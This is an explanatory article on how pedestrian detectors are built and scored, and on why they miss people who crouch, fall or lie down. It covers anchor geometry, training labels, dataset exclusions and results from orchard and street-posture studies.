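# Detecting pedestrians in unusual poses, clothing and settings: how machine vision generalises and how it compares with human sight

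## What a pedestrian detector does and how it is scored

A pedestrian detector is a learned program that finds the people in a camera image and returns a rectangle around each one, called a bounding box, with a confidence score. Car makers use detectors in systems that warn the driver or brake. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, put the working standard for such systems at about 90% of people found, with almost no false alarms. That is good enough while a driver is also watching the road, but a driverless car needs a much better detector.

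Detectors learn from street images in which annotators have drawn boxes around people, most of whom are standing or walking. But people near roads also fall, crouch to change a tyre, lie injured on the asphalt, use wheelchairs or wear carnival costumes. Detectors find some of these people less reliably, and the usual scores do not show by how much, partly because the scoring rules exclude many of them.

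### From image to boxes

*Pedestrian Detection: A Benchmark* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2009) presented the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, filmed from a car in and around Los Angeles in frames 640 pixels wide and 480 high. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, ran such frames through an adapted version of Faster R-CNN, a detector design on which many others build. They first doubled each frame's width and height because the original program handled small figures poorly. A convolutional network, a stack of learned filters, then turned the pixels into feature maps. These are grids in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. With one cell for every eight pixels across and down, the enlarged frame became a grid of 160 by 120 cells.

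At each cell the network places a set of anchors, which are template boxes of fixed size and shape. *Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains that for k anchors at one position, the network outputs 4k numbers, which shift and stretch the anchors to fit whatever is there, and 2k scores for "object" and "not object". Zhang and colleagues used 11 anchor sizes, which gives more than 200,000 candidate boxes per frame. They sensibly based the sizes on the people in the training images, but these sizes fit some bodies better than others.

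The detector keeps the candidates with the best object scores. A second stage uses the features inside each candidate to score it as person or background and to adjust its box again. One-stage designs such as YOLO and SSD score boxes over the whole grid in a single pass, without a separate proposal step. Some detectors use no anchors. The one that Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) built for *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* predicts a centre point and a height for each person, but no width.

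By this stage a single pedestrian usually has many overlapping boxes. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-best remaining box. Developers normally write this rule by hand. Braun and colleagues found that certain poses produce two boxes so different in shape that the rule keeps both and counts one person twice. They also found that it deleted the boxes of some real people because they stood too close to someone else. Allowing less overlap would remove the duplicates but delete more real people.

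The last step discards the remaining boxes that score below the confidence threshold. Developers choose this threshold, and it strongly affects how many people the detector misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that one detector, ALFNet, missed 7% of people with the threshold at zero, 34% at 0.25, 44% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.75. A person counted as missed may therefore have had a box in the right place whose score, say 0.2, was below the threshold.

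### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with those of the annotators, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area the two boxes share ÷ area they cover together

In an invented example, the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Pedestrian benchmarks usually accept anything above 0.5, so this counts as a hit. Suppose instead that the person is lying down, in a box 100 wide and 40 high, and the detector returns an upright box, 40 wide and 100 high, with the same centre. The boxes now share 1,600 pixels and together cover 6,400, so the IoU is 0.25. This counts as two errors, a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector's box is centred on the person.

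Dollár, Wojek and colleagues (2011), in *Pedestrian Detection: An Evaluation of the State of the Art*, set out the matching rule that later benchmarks largely follow. Detections with the highest confidence get the first choice of annotated boxes, and each annotated box can match only one detection. A matched person is a true positive (TP), an unmatched person a false negative (FN), and a left-over detection a false positive (FP). Two measures follow:

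Miss rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN)

False positives per image (FPPI) = FP ÷ number of images

The miss rate and the number of false alarms are useful only together, because a detector could miss almost nobody by covering the whole image in boxes, or avoid all false alarms by returning no boxes.

The standard summary is the log-average miss rate (LAMR). One sets the threshold so that the detector makes 0.01 false positives per image and notes the miss rate, then does the same at eight more settings up to one false positive per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The LAMR is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

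LAMR = exp[ (1/9) × Σ ln MR(f) ], for f = 10^−2, 10^−1.75, …, 10^0

If the miss rate falls in a straight line on a log-log plot, from 40% at the strict end to 10% at the lenient end, the LAMR is 20%, the same as the miss rate at the midpoint, 0.1 FPPI. Dollár and colleagues note that the LAMR and the miss rate at 0.1 FPPI are generally close. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 FPPI as a reasonable working point for a real system. The camera that Braun and colleagues used in a car took 20 frames a second. At that rate, 0.1 FPPI means two false boxes every second, too many for a car to brake for each one.

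General object detection prefers average precision (AP), and pedestrian papers increasingly report it too. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, TP ÷ (TP + FP). Recall is the share of people found, which is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision, and AP averages precision along that curve. In the version that Braun and colleagues give, there are eleven points:

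AP = (1/11) × Σ p(r), for r = 0, 0.1, …, 1

Here p(r) is the best precision the detector reaches at any threshold where recall is at least r. Many papers now also average AP over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, which heavily penalises loose boxes. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) reports that the same detector scores 62.1% on CityPersons with the IoU requirement at 0.50 and 38.6% with the wider average. For automotive use, Dollár and colleagues preferred miss rate against FPPI, because a driving system can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms per image, however crowded the street is. LAMR and AP figures cannot be converted into one another, so comparing papers that use different measures is of little use.

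### Who appears in the road datasets

Three collections of images come up constantly in this research.

| Dataset | Where | Images | People labelled | Those who sit or lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Los Angeles area | 250,000 video frames | 350,000 boxes, about 2,300 individuals | No posture label |
| CityPersons | 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries | 5,000 | About 35,000 | Sitting and unusual postures labelled, then ignored in scoring |
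| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 European countries | Over 47,300 | Over 238,200 | Tagged, then ignored in scoring |

In 2009, Dollár and colleagues distinguished "person" datasets, which show people in any pose, from "pedestrian" datasets, which show people standing or walking, and they concentrated on pedestrians. CityPersons is the only one of the three datasets with a published breakdown by posture: 83% of its people walk, run or stand, 10% ride a bicycle or motorbike, and 5% sit. The remaining 2% or so are in other postures, which would presumably include lying in the road.

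An ignored person does not affect the detector's score, whether the detector finds or misses them. For a standing person, the annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, and a program adds a box whose width is 0.41 of its height. Zhang and colleagues knew of no such uniform rule for people who sit or stretch, so they ignored them. EuroCity Persons uses boxes drawn tightly around the body, which would suit any posture, but its scoring rules still exempt people tagged as sitting or lying. TU Delft runs the dataset's public leaderboard, which has separate columns for small people and partly hidden people but none for posture. The leading entry, submitted in 2020, has a LAMR of 4.2% on the standard test and 21.6% on partly hidden people.

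Caltech's rules have a similar effect. In their 2011 paper, Dollár and colleagues set every box's width to 0.41 times its height, keeping the height and centre unchanged, expressly so that pose would not affect the scoring. This is reasonable for a walker, whose swinging legs change the width of the box from frame to frame. But a box 100 pixels wide and 40 high around somebody lying across the road would shrink to 16 pixels wide.

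The usual test subset, called "reasonable", also has a height limit. It includes only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and not too heavily hidden. With the Caltech camera, a standing adult of 1.8 metres is 50 pixels tall at 36 metres. Somebody lying across the road, perhaps 30 centimetres high, would reach 50 pixels only at well under ten metres. Even without any rule about posture, the standard test would therefore exclude most people lying on the road because they are too short in the image.

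### Unusual in what way, and how unusual

A person can differ from the usual pedestrian in posture, outline or setting. Unusual postures include lying, falling, crouching and climbing. A wheelchair, a costume or a long cape can make the outline unfamiliar even when the body is upright. An ordinary person in an ordinary posture can also appear in an unusual setting, such as the middle lane of a motorway. Setting matters to a learned program because pedestrians tend to appear in the same places. In the Caltech frames, they occupy a narrow horizontal band across the middle of the image.

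Real cases can combine unusual poses, clothing and settings. A motorcyclist lying on a motorway after a crash, in helmet and leathers, is unusual in all three respects, and if a detector misses him, that one image can't show which of them caused the miss. A test of posture therefore has to hold clothing and setting constant. The way a dataset classifies people also affects what its scores measure. EuroCity Persons labels wheelchair users as "riders", together with cyclists, so its pedestrian scores don't cover them.

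A posture is out of distribution if it is unlike anything in the training data, and under-represented if it appears in only a small share of the examples. Developers can show a detector its few examples of crouching people more often during training, but if there are none, someone has to find or create them. If a detector copes with a posture that makes up 1% of its training examples, this shows that it can learn from few cases, but is little evidence that it would cope with a posture absent from its training data.

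In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a posture was rare in a detector's training or absent from it. CityPersons contains roughly 1,750 sitting people and perhaps 700 in other postures, so these are rare in the dataset but not absent. However, Zhang and colleagues trained their baseline detectors only on people who were walking, running or standing, and excluded the rest from the background examples too. Seated people therefore appeared in the images but were not used as training examples. The distinction depends on which labelled examples were used in training, and papers do not always describe them well enough to tell.

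Counting boxes can also mislead, because one person can supply many of them. A pedestrian in the Caltech video stays in view for about five seconds on average, at 30 frames a second, so one man crouching by the kerb would supply about 150 boxes. These are a poor substitute for boxes of 150 different crouching people.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 people, 60 of them in unusual poses such as lying in the road. In this invented example, the detector misses half of those 60, which is 30 people, and 5% of the other 940, which is 47. It misses 77 people in total, so its overall miss rate is 7.7%. That rate makes the detector look decent, even though it misses half the people in unusual poses.

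If the developers then halve the misses among the 940 and change nothing for the 60, the miss rate drops to about 5.4%, and they can report real progress. If the benchmark ignores the 60, the published miss rate for the original detector is 5.0%, which counts none of the misses in that group. The obvious fix is to report the small group separately, though small groups give rough figures. Missing 30 out of 60 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 37% to 63%.

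Dollár and colleagues made a split of this kind in 2009, based on the shape of the box. At one false positive per image, the best detector of the time missed 44% of people whose boxes had ordinary proportions and 61% of those whose boxes were unusually wide or narrow. We can infer little from these figures about how well detectors find people on the ground, because those detectors are obsolete and a long stride was enough to put a person in the second group. In 2018, Braun and colleagues examined the errors of a much better detector and still found people in rare poses among those it missed, but they showed examples without giving a rate.

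Feifel and colleagues grouped pedestrians by distance rather than posture. They picked out the clearly visible people within about 22 metres, the distance in which a car at 30 km/h can stop by automatic braking. The CityPersons validation images contain 348 such people and 1,269 clearly visible ones further away. Of the four detector designs they compared, the one that came last on the standard test, with an average LAMR of 11.6%, had the second-best result for people close to the car. It missed 4.5% of them by the corresponding measure, although the margins of error on this measure overlap too much for a firm ranking. The few people at most immediate risk from the car had little effect on the overall ranking because there were many more distant pedestrians.

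## How a detector comes to miss a person who is not upright

A detector can miss a person at several points between the camera image and the final list of boxes. Its anchors may fit only standing bodies, or its training labels may mark a patch that contains a lying body as background. Its features may respond weakly to a rotated body, so that the person's score falls below the threshold. The rules that clean up the output may delete a correct box. Anchor geometry is the easiest of these causes to check because it needs only arithmetic. It matters for people who are lying down but very little for people who are kneeling.

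### Upright templates

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?*, built a detector called RPN+BF whose anchors were all 0.41 times as wide as they were high, the average ratio for pedestrians in the Caltech data. The anchors came in nine sizes, starting at 40 pixels high. The team dropped the wider anchors of the original Faster R-CNN because few training examples matched them, which made them noisy and harmed accuracy. This was a sensible choice for detecting people who stand and walk.

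Suppose a standing person's box is 41 units wide and 100 high, and turn it on its side, so that it is 100 wide and 41 high. An upright anchor with the same centre shares only a square of 41 by 41 with it:

Shared area = 41 × 41 = 1,681

Area covered together = 4,100 + 4,100 − 1,681 = 6,519

IoU = 1,681 ÷ 6,519 = 0.26

A larger anchor would cover more of the body but also more of the road, and a smaller one would cover less of the body, so no other size does better. More generally, if a person's box has a width-to-height ratio r above 0.41, the best overlap that any upright anchor can reach is

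Best IoU = s ÷ (2 − s), where s = √(0.41 ÷ r)

A person lying across the road, 1.8 metres long and 30 centimetres high from the side, has a box with a width-to-height ratio of 6, and the best upright anchor reaches an overlap of only 0.15. Kneeling changes the ratio much less. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) shows a kneeling construction worker whose box has a ratio of 0.60, for which an upright anchor can reach an overlap of 0.70. The best overlap drops below 0.5 only once the ratio passes about 0.92, when the box is nearly square. Anchor shape is therefore probably not the reason if a detector misses someone kneeling like this worker.

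The detector also adjusts each anchor before it returns a box. To fit the lying person, it would have to multiply the anchor's width and divide its height by 2.4. If it returns the upright box instead, the benchmark counts both a miss and a false alarm, so it scores worse than if it had returned nothing.

Networks can learn large adjustments to their anchors when they have the examples. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) tested different anchors on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Their detector's mean average precision across the 20 kinds was 69.9% with anchors of three shapes and 69.8% with square anchors alone. Wide anchors also don't guarantee that a detector will handle unusual poses well. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) gave RPN+BF anchors that fitted lying and falling people in orchards, and it still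 did far worse on unusual poses than on ordinary ones. The shape of the anchors can make a lying person harder to detect, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### Which anchors count as a person in training

During training, a program labels each anchor as person or background according to its overlap with the annotated boxes, and the network learns to reproduce those labels. The overlap cut-offs differ between detectors. The table compares Faster R-CNN and RPN+BF with RPN+, which Huang and Ramanan (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, built for pedestrians in dangerous situations. The last column applies each detector's cut-offs to the upright anchor on the lying person.

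| Detector | Labelled as person | Labelled as background | Upright anchor with IoU 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Above 0.7, plus the best match for each person | Below 0.3 | Background, unless it is the best match |
| RPN+BF | Above 0.5 | Everything else | Background |
| RPN+ | Above 0.5 | Below 0.2 | Left out of training |

Faster R-CNN and RPN+ also have anchors of other shapes, so they depend less on the upright ones. One of Faster R-CNN's anchor shapes is twice as wide as it is high. An anchor of that shape would overlap the lying person by 0.83 and count as a person under any of the three rules. RPN+BF has no such anchor, so its rule, taken literally, labels every anchor on a lying person as background. But its developers reused Faster R-CNN's code and may have kept its exception for the best match without mentioning it.

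Ren and colleagues added that exception for the rare cases in which no anchor passes 0.7. It gives every annotated person at least one positive example, but the labels become inconsistent if all the anchors are upright. For the lying person, the anchor 100 units high is the best match, so it is labelled as a person. The next size up in RPN+BF, 130 units high, covers more of the body but is labelled as background because its overlap is only 0.25. Several anchors may also tie for the best match, because moving an upright anchor some way towards the head or feet does not change the overlap.

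The labels also determine what the network learns about the shape of boxes. Ren and colleagues train the anchor stage by minimising

L = (1/N_cls) × Σ L_cls(p, p\*) + λ × (1/N_reg) × Σ p\* × L_reg(t, t\*)

Here p is the predicted probability that an anchor contains an object, and p\* is its label, 1 or 0. The predicted adjustment to the anchor is t, and the correct one is t\*. N_cls, N_reg and λ only set the balance between the two sums. Because p\* multiplies each term in the second sum, the network learns adjustments only from positive anchors. The correct width adjustment is the logarithm of the person's width divided by the anchor's, which is close to zero for most walkers and ln(100 ÷ 41) = 0.89 for the lying person. If no anchor on a lying person is positive, the network never trains on such a large adjustment.

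Another common training step could make this worse. Developers collect the background patches that a detector has mistaken for people and train it further on them. In their work on RPN+BF, Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered one detector's log-average miss rate on Caltech from 16.2% to 14.3%. But if the labels mark a person lying down as background and the detector rightly gives that patch a high score, the patch will be collected as a mistake and further training will push its score down.

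All this follows from the rules, but no published test seems to have retrained one detector under each rule and counted the people lying down that it misses. Developers can avoid training a detector to treat such people as background by leaving them out of the background examples, as the CityPersons team did with sitting people. However, this doesn't teach the detector to recognise them.

### Features learned from upright bodies

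A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so, as Ren and colleagues point out, the same function can find an object that has moved, at least to within the spacing of the grid. Convolution does not guarantee this for rotation. A filter that responds to two vertical legs below a torso may not respond when the legs lie beside the torso. The network can learn other filters for lying bodies, but it needs examples of them, and the usual practice of mirroring training images from left to right only produces more upright people.

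This explanation of why rotation is hard is plausible, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy a detector loses. Rendered scenes allow a partial test, because a program can change a person's posture and keep everything else the same. Agarwal and colleagues rendered 200 construction scenes in two versions, one with every human figure standing and one with the same figures posed like real workers, some of whom kneel or bend. They ran YOLO11s, a small general detector, on both versions after fine-tuning it on 200 photographs of construction workers. It found 54.6% of the 968 figures when they were standing, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower when they were posed like workers.

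A kneeling figure is also shorter in the image, which makes it harder to find. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 130 well-separated figures, matching the heights of the standing and posed ones. The gap was 29 points at natural size, 18 when they reduced the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, and 25 when they enlarged the posed figures instead. Height therefore explains only part of the gap. The rest could come from the unfamiliar arrangement of the limbs, the changed outline, or limbs that hide one another, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

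The figures in these scenes are artificial. When the team replaced one set of standing figures with another, recall changed by about 17 points, as much as changing posture did. The gap on a real street may therefore not be the same size.

### Few examples, and fewer after filtering

Pezzementi and colleagues suspect that detectors neglect unusual poses because such poses are rare, making up only 5.8% of the examples from their orange groves. But rare examples can still account for a large share of the training loss. If a network scored 98 upright people at 0.95 each and two lying people at 0.2 each, the usual logarithmic loss, −ln p for a person scored p, would be 0.05 for each upright person and 1.61 for each lying one. The two lying people would then supply 39% of the loss on people, so training would put considerable pressure on the network to detect them.

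However, the network can reduce this loss by memorising two specific bodies in two specific places, which does not help it detect a third. The variety of the rare examples therefore probably matters at least as much as their number. The 700 or so people in unusual postures in CityPersons have to cover every such posture, from every direction and at every distance.

Automatic data collection can make rare postures even rarer in a dataset. Agarwal and colleagues examined a program that gathers people from construction images and estimates their joint positions. It keeps a person only if the detector's confidence is at least 0.5 and the average uncertainty about the joints is at most 150 millimetres. Of the 3,762 people it kept, 84 (about 2%) were kneeling, squatting or bent double. The team also looked for these postures among the rejected people, using four clues, such as the shape of the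 bounding box and the appearance of the cropped image. Depending on the clue, people in these postures passed the filter 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as everyone else.

That range is wide because each clue is wrong about some people, especially those who are hard to see, and nobody has checked the rejected examples by hand. But the direction is the same for all four. Most of the difference seems to come from the limit on joint uncertainty, which has little to do with whether the person's box is correct. The team advises keeping good boxes for training detectors even when the joints are uncertain. This sounds right, though they have not yet shown that it improves a detector.

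### Located, but scored as background

A detector may box a person correctly but give the box a confidence score too low to count as a detection. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) found that this was the main cause of misses in two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the one-stage RetinaNet. They tested both on COCO, a photograph collection covering 80 kinds of object, including people. For each object missed at an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold of 0.3, they checked the detector's internal boxes and scores to find which stage had failed.

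Faster R-CNN missed 29% of the objects. In 58% of these misses, at least one candidate box fitted the object, but the classifier scored every such box as background. In 20%, no candidate box fitted, and in 12% the detector labelled the object as the wrong kind. Duplicate removal deleted a correct box in 7%, and in 2.5% the final adjustment spoiled a box that had fitted. RetinaNet skips the first round of selection and keeps all its anchor boxes, more than 160,000 for a small image. It rarely lacked a box that fitted, but 78% of its misses came from scoring objects as background. Larger feature networks hardly changed these proportions.

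Most of these objects are not people, and there is no separate figure for people in unusual positions, so the percentages can't be applied directly to lying pedestrians. In a detector whose anchors are all upright, the share of misses with no suitable box could well be higher. Miller and colleagues also tested cups, bottles and books that a person had rotated in front of a robot, which is closer to an unusual pose. The most common failure in this test was mistaking one kind of object for another, and they suspect that the training images lacked these views. A detector whose only class is "pedestrian" can only confuse a person with the background, so the same weakness would presumably show up as a low score.

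Lowering the confidence threshold can recover people whom the detector has located, as it did with ALFNet, but it can't recover a person if the detector has placed no suitable box around them. Miller and colleagues suggest that a system could also treat disagreement between the detector's internal scores as a warning that it may have missed an object. Whenever Faster R-CNN's classifier wrongly scored an object as background, the earlier stage had marked the same area as likely to contain something.

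### Duplicate removal and hand-set limits

Non-maximum suppression usually deletes a box only if it overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than about 0.5. If a detector returns both a flat box and an upright box for one lying person, they overlap by only 0.26, so both remain, like the double boxes that Braun and colleagues saw. The benchmark then counts one hit and one false alarm.

A detector can also discard a correct box because a badly placed one has a higher score, as happened in the 7% of cases above. Someone standing over a casualty is unlikely to cause this, because the two people's boxes have such different shapes. Two casualties lying side by side are more at risk, because their boxes may nearly coincide when seen from a low camera. Both comparisons are inferences from the rule, and there seem to be no published counts of such cases.

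Developers may add their own limits, such as a minimum height for a box or a rule that people can appear only in a certain band of the image. A minimum height would exclude most people lying on the road, just as the 50-pixel limit excludes them from the standard test. Car makers seldom publish such limits, so it is only plausible that these limits cause misses on the road. Where a size limit is necessary, the area of the box is a fairer measure than its height. Pezzementi and colleagues grouped people by area partly because it is less sensitive to pose.

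Agarwal and colleagues examined a program whose method of correcting for camera tilt breaks down when people are not upright. It assumed that the direction from a person's ankles to the pelvis is up. In images of workers who knelt or bent over, this sometimes gave nearly the opposite direction from an estimate based on the surrounding scene. The program used the result only to sort postures into groups, but a similar assumption in a vehicle's software would fail for people in these postures.

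### Detectors without anchors

Many newer detectors have no anchors, which removes some of these causes. Liu, Hasan and Liao (2019), in *Center and Scale Prediction*, trained a network called CSP to mark each pedestrian's centre and predict their height. The training labels depend on where the centre is, not on overlap with an anchor, so a person lying down who has an annotated box is a positive example like anyone else.

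For pedestrians, however, CSP then draws a box 0.41 times as wide as it is high. Whatever height it predicts for the lying person, the IoU cannot exceed 0.26. An anchor-based detector can reshape an anchor with that overlap, but CSP has no later step that widens the box. Liu and colleagues did predict the width for faces, which vary more in shape, but doing so for pedestrians gave slightly worse results. The usual pedestrian tests ignore people who are lying down, so detecting them better would not have improved the score. Other anchor-free detectors predict the distance from a point to each of the box's four sides, which allows a box of any shape.

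Query-based detectors, the best known of which is DETR (2020), start with a fixed set of learned vectors called queries. Each query produces either a box and a score or the output "no object". During training, a matching procedure assigns each annotated person to exactly one query so that the total error in scores and boxes is as low as possible. A person lying down therefore always provides a positive training example, however wide the box. Training also penalises any second query that detects the same person, so these detectors usually need no separate step to remove duplicates.

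| Cause of misses | Anchor-based | Anchor-free | Query-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright templates | If all anchors are upright | If the width is fixed, as in CSP | No |
| Labels that depend on overlap with anchors | Yes | No | No |
| Features learned from upright bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few and similar examples of rare postures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low scores for people it has located | Yes | Yes | Yes |
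| Duplicate removal | Yes | Usually | Usually not |
| Hand-set limits on height or position | If developers add them | If developers add them | If developers add them |

The construction scenes give some support to the idea that problems remain without anchors. YOLO11s has no anchors, yet it found fewer of the posed figures than of the standing ones, even when their heights matched. Agarwal and colleagues also tested OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, which detects whatever a text prompt names. It has no upright templates either, and it found 15 percentage points fewer of the posed figures, or 10 points fewer at matched height. Among the 130 well-separated figures, though, the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. Miller and colleagues left anchor-free detectors and transformer-based ones such as DETR to future work, so their breakdown of misses does not show whether low scores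 are as dominant a cause in these designs.

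## Detection rates for people who crouch, fall or lie down

Few published tests give a separate detection rate for people who are not upright. The 2017 orchard study by Pezzementi and colleagues gives one for a group of people who fall, lie on the ground or stand on ladders. Every detector scored lower on this group than on people in ordinary poses, but the drop varied widely. The detectors are now obsolete, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current detector would miss such people. The study's comparisons between detectors and between training sets are more useful.

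### Mannequins and ladders in the orchards

The team, at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), wanted to know whether detectors built for streets would also work on driverless farm machines. They filmed people among the trees from a tractor in a Florida orange grove and a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard. Their benchmark has 76,662 labelled images of people and about 19,000 images with nobody in them. Caltech's scoring rules adjust every bounding box to the proportions of a person walking, but the NREC team left the boxes unchanged because adjusting them would have badly distorted the difficult cases.

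The "unusual" group contains people falling into the row, people lying in it, and people on ladders. For safety, a mannequin replaced the person in every scene of falling or lying down. The "typical" group combines crouching people with those standing or walking, so the study gives no separate rate for crouching.

The team scored detectors by average detection rate (ADR), which averages the share of people found over 45 combinations of settings:

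ADR = (1/45) × Σ [1 − MR(u, f)], for u = 0.3, 0.4, …, 0.7 and f = 10^−3, 10^−2.75, …, 10^−1

The IoU required for a box to count as correct is u, and f is the number of false positives per image. An IoU of 0.3 is enough for a machine that only has to detect that somebody is there, and 0.7 suits one that has to work with the person. At the camera's 7.5 frames a second, the values of f range from about one false positive every two minutes to nearly one a second. These limits are ten times as strict as those used for the log-average miss rate. An ADR of 14% therefore doesn't mean that a detector would find 14% of people at any particular setting, and it would find more at a more lenient one.

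| Detector | Training images | ADR, typical poses (%) | ADR, unusual poses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN+BF | Both orchards | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| MS-CNN | Both orchards | 59.5 | 19.1 |
| DetectNet | Both orchards | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| MFC | Both orchards | 62.7 | 41.1 |
| MFC | Oranges only | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| MFC | Apples only | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| MFC | Both orchards and Caltech | 60.1 | 38.1 |

RPN+BF and MS-CNN were among the best street detectors of the time, DetectNet was a general program from Nvidia, and MFC (Multiscale Foveal Context) was the team's own design. MS-CNN and MFC were only 3 points apart on typical poses but 22 points apart on unusual ones, so a comparison using only ordinary pedestrians would have made them look almost equal.

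Pezzementi and colleagues credit MFC's lead on unusual poses to its 25 box templates, five of which they added to fit those poses. They argue that other detectors use one model to fit every pose. However, RPN+BF had the same 25 templates and still scored 27 points lower, so templates alone can't explain the gap. MFC also examines an area of 300 by 300 pixels around each possible person, which takes in the ground and any shadow, and learns a separate scoring filter for each template, whereas RPN+BF rescales all its candidates to one size and passes them to a single classifier. The team didn't test these differences one at a time on unusual poses, so it is unclear which mattered. They also designed MFC themselves and adapted MS-CNN only to the size of the images, which may have favoured MFC.

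### Oranges against apples

The clearest evidence about training data comes from two versions of MFC, each trained on images from a single orchard. The version trained on oranges did slightly better than the one trained on apples on typical poses, but it scored 13.0% on unusual poses, against 37.6% for the apple version. About 1 in 17 of the orange images show an unusual pose, compared with about 1 in 6 of the apple images. If those shares also hold within the training images, the orange version was trained on roughly 1,300 examples of unusual poses and the apple version on 2,600, even though the apple set is smaller overall. The orange version did badly on unusual poses even though they were under-represented in the orange images, not absent.

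The two versions differ in the orchard where they trained as well as in how much relevant training they had. Based on the same shares, about two thirds of the unusual test images come from the apple orchard, which favours the version trained there. But the change of orchard probably explains less than half of the difference in scores. On apple images in all poses, training on oranges instead of apples lowered MFC's score from 61.1% to 43.4%, a relative fall of 29%, while on unusual poses the orange version scored 65% lower than the apple version.

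Ladders are harder to rule out as a cause of part of the 25-point difference. They seem to appear only in the apple recordings, in which case the orange version was trained without any images of people on ladders. A person on a ladder is upright, unlike someone lying in the grass, but both count towards the same score, and the study gives no separate figures for ladders, falls and lying people.

When the team added Caltech's images of upright city pedestrians to the training images from both orchards, MFC's score on unusual poses fell by 3 points, and its score on typical poses fell by almost as much. These changes are small and appear to come from a single training run, but they provide no evidence that more pictures of people walking help a detector find people on the ground.

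Several other features of the recordings limit what the scores can show about posture:

- Weeds and grass partly hid the mannequins on the ground, especially in the orange grove, and each fall began at the edge of the trees. Visibility can matter more than posture. MFC scored 70.4% on moving people and 56.4% on people who stayed in place, although the moving people took up more varied poses. The team suggests that moving people were less often hidden and spent less time far away.
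- A mannequin may be easier or harder to find than a person. It has a fixed shape that a detector can memorise, but it doesn't curl up, put out a hand or try to rise.
- Only eleven people appear in the whole dataset. The team kept each set of recordings of one person in one outfit on the same side of the split between training and testing, but the same person in other clothes could appear on both sides.

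### Smaller gaps among people on their feet

A much larger study examines the posture of people in streets, though nearly all of it concerns small variations in how they stand and walk. For *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, researchers in Karlsruhe and Boston ran eight detectors on 34,720 images from EuroCity Persons, in which annotators had marked the joints of 194,909 people. Five were pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons. The other three were YOLOv12 detectors: two general ones trained on COCO and one that the team fine-tuned on CityPersons.

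A program sorted the people by their joint angles. It labelled them "non-aligned" if a knee bent by more than 12 degrees or the legs spread more than 10 degrees from the hips, as in a stride. Everyone else was "aligned", which mostly means standing still with the legs together. An elbow counted as bent only if the forearm turned at least 90 degrees away from the line of the upper arm, which means that many slightly bent arms counted as straight. The team also grouped people by whether they faced the car, faced away or stood side-on.

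For each pair of groups, the team subtracted one miss rate from the other. The table gives the average difference across the eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25. At that threshold, the detectors missed 22.5% of people overall.

| Missed more often | Missed less often | Share of people in the test images | Gap in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs aligned | Legs apart or bent | 38.9% and 61.1% | 6.8 |
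| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 74.7% and 25.3% | 4.9 |
| Side view | Back view | 31.3% and 30.1% | 6.3 |
| Front view | Back view | 38.6% and 30.1% | 3.3 |
| Side view | Front view | 31.3% and 38.6% | 3.0 |

Rarity could explain the result for legs, because standing with the legs together is the less common posture, but it can't explain the results for elbows or viewing direction. Three quarters of the people have straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. Back views are the rarest of the three directions, yet the detectors missed them least. However, these shares describe the test images, and the detectors were trained on CityPersons or COCO, where the shares may differ. CityPersons also shows European streets, so straight arms are probably more common there too, but COCO contains many photographs of people holding or using things. A bent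 arm may make a person's outline easier to tell from a post or a tree, though the team did not test this.

With so many people, even tiny gaps pass a test of statistical significance, so the team also calculated Cohen's h, a measure of size that does not depend on the number of people:

h = 2 × arcsin √MR₁ − 2 × arcsin √MR₂

Miss rates of 26.8% and 20%, for example, give h = 0.16, which is also the study's average for legs. The average for elbows is 0.12. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so these gaps are modest. When the team kept only people taller than 110 pixels, every gap kept its direction and none changed by more than 1.5 percentage points, so distance doesn't explain the gaps.

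The team concluded that Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest bias. The bias finding holds in percentage points but is less clear relative to each detector's miss rate. At the 0.25 threshold, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of people, and the gap between side and back views was 2.5 points, or 45% of its miss rate. ALFNet missed 34.1%, with a gap of 9.8 points, or 29% of its miss rate. A better detector still misses fewer people in both groups, but its misses may be less evenly spread. Comparisons between the detectors are also rough because the same confidence threshold can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

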